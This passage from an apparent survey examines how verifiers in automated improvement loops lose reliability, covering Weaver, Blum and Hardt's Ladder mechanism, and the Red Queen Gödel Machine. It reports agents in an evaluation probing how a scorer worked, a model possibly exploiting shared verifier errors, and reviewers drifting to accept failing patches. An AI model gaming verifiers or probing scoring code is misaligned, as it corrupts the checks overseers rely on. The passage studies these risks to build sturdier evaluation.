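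Weaver needs some labeled answers to estimate p. The researchers used labels for 1% of the questions, about five to ten per set. When they trained an ordinary weighted combination on so few labels, its accuracy was about 20% lower on average than with all the labels. One refinement of Weaver groups questions by their observed ratio of correct to incorrect answers, and this grouping seems to require many more labels.

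A bigger weakness is that Weaver assumes verifiers make independent errors. If two verifiers make the same mistakes, Weaver can overestimate their accuracy because they agree, and give both more weight. The researchers found that each additional verifier helped less, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. They tested Weaver only on answers from a fixed model, and a model trained to earn high scores from Weaver might learn to exploit the errors the verifiers share.

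### What repeated scoring reveals

Even a verifier with hidden data can become less reliable as a loop keeps using it. A proposer that sees the verifier's scores can bias them much more than selection alone would. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with a contest to predict hidden yes-or-no labels. A participant submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes the majority answer for each label. Each list kept matches the hidden labels slightly better than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages.

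With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random lists, the best single list would score about 52.6%. The combined list would score about 61% but would still get only 50% of new labels right, because the participant has learned only about these particular labels. With k submitted lists and n hidden labels, the combined list's false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n).

The Ladder mechanism limits what participants can learn from the scores. It stores the lowest error rate reported so far, R, and a margin, η. If a new submission's error rate is below R − η, the mechanism reports the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, it reports R again, so a participant can't distinguish a slightly better submission from a much worse one.

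An error rate between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times, so the reports contain little information, however cleverly the participant chooses submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable margin, the reported best rate is very likely to stay close to the true error rate of the best submission so far. The difference is at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, so even a very large number raises the guaranteed error only slightly. The amount of data matters more, since halving the guaranteed error takes roughly eight times as many labels. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the expression is about 0.16 even before multiplying by the constant, so the guarantee is weak for a contest of this size.

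The mechanism did better in practice. Blum and Hardt also tested a version that sets its margin with a statistical test instead of a fixed value. Against random submissions, its bias was no larger than luck would explain. They then used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest, and the rankings barely changed.

The guarantee covers only the best score, and it assumes that one mechanism handles all submissions. If a participant has several accounts, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, according to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015). A loop in which many agents share their results should therefore treat them all as one participant. In AIDE², the outer agent could read the private grade of every earlier candidate, which reveals far more than the Ladder would.

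A loop that reverts every change without a reported improvement can also discard real improvements smaller than the margin. Five changes might each improve the score by half the margin, and together by more than twice the margin, but the loop would discard them one at a time. Testing several such changes together could recover the gain.

A proposer may also try to learn about the verifier by means other than its scores. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an OpenAI evaluation in which agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Limiting what the scores reveal doesn't help if agents can reach the scoring code or its records, so developers must also restrict access to those.

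### Improving the verifier during the loop

A fixed verifier stops being informative once nearly every candidate passes it. In *Who evaluates the evaluator* (July 2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues from the University of Cambridge and other institutions propose a system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, that improves agents and their evaluators together. Each candidate is a collection of code that contains an agent that does a task, such as writing scientific papers, and an evaluator that judges the results. A third agent edits all of the candidate's code, including its own.

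Between checkpoints, the system uses one fixed evaluator to score every paper-writing agent. Meanwhile, it tests new evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For evaluators that review papers, the anchor consists of papers that people had accepted or rejected. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on the anchor. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable. The code that runs the search and calculates scores never changes.

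*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible values given their results. An evaluator that judged four of five examples correctly gets an estimate of about 0.42, while one that judged 80 of 100 correctly gets more than 0.7. This makes it harder for a new evaluator to win on a few lucky judgments. The number of evaluations between checkpoints doubles each time, which keeps the total amount of rescoring of old candidates manageable.

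In a run where the reviewer was never replaced, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its verdicts could no longer guide the search. In the main comparison, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from a writer that had evolved with its reviewer and 21.8% from one that had evolved against a fixed reviewer, at about the same search cost. A longer search raised the 38.8% to 40.5%. But the four reviewers' acceptance rates for that writer ranged from 5% to 86%, and no people judged the papers. The result shows that the papers appealed to more AI reviewers, but not necessarily that they were better research.

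The gains were smaller on proofs. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 on 20 olympiad problems, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. Without the grader that had evolved alongside the prover, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the coding agent solved 82.1% of the 28 held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent evolved with a fixed evaluator. The difference is only two tasks, and it is unclear whether better reviewing produced it. The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times, but the best coding agent appeared after the third replacement, when reviewers were still accepting nearly every patch, including those that failed the tests. Most accepted code edits changed parts that the coder and reviewer shared, and these edits may have helped more than the reviewers' verdicts did.

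The last reviewer was better at telling correct patches from incorrect ones. On 337 patches that it and earlier reviewers had both judged, it accepted 47% of the patches that passed the tests and 19% of those that failed. The earlier reviewers had accepted 89% and 85%. Acceptance by the last reviewer therefore multiplied the odds that a patch was correct by about 2.5, while acceptance by the earlier reviewers barely changed those odds. However, the last reviewer also rejected more than half of the correct patches.

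Without an anchor of known answers, a writer and a reviewer could both seem to improve merely by coming to favor the same style. Iacob and colleagues therefore argue that tests of new evaluators must continue to include known answers. They acknowledge that this limits progress, because an evaluator learns to reproduce the anchor's judgments, including any mistakes. The anchor may also differ from what the agents produce. The paper reviewer in the comparison system accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, a difference that an anchor of only human-written papers could not reveal.

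To correct this, the system collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and it rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates. It agreed with 80% of the human decisions, while the comparison system's reviewer agreed with 88%. But nobody had checked whether the collected papers deserved rejection, so the reward may also have taught the reviewer to reject good papers.

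The selection effect also applies to the anchor, because the system uses the same examples to choose among evaluators at every checkpoint. The researchers therefore used separate test examples for the final comparison.
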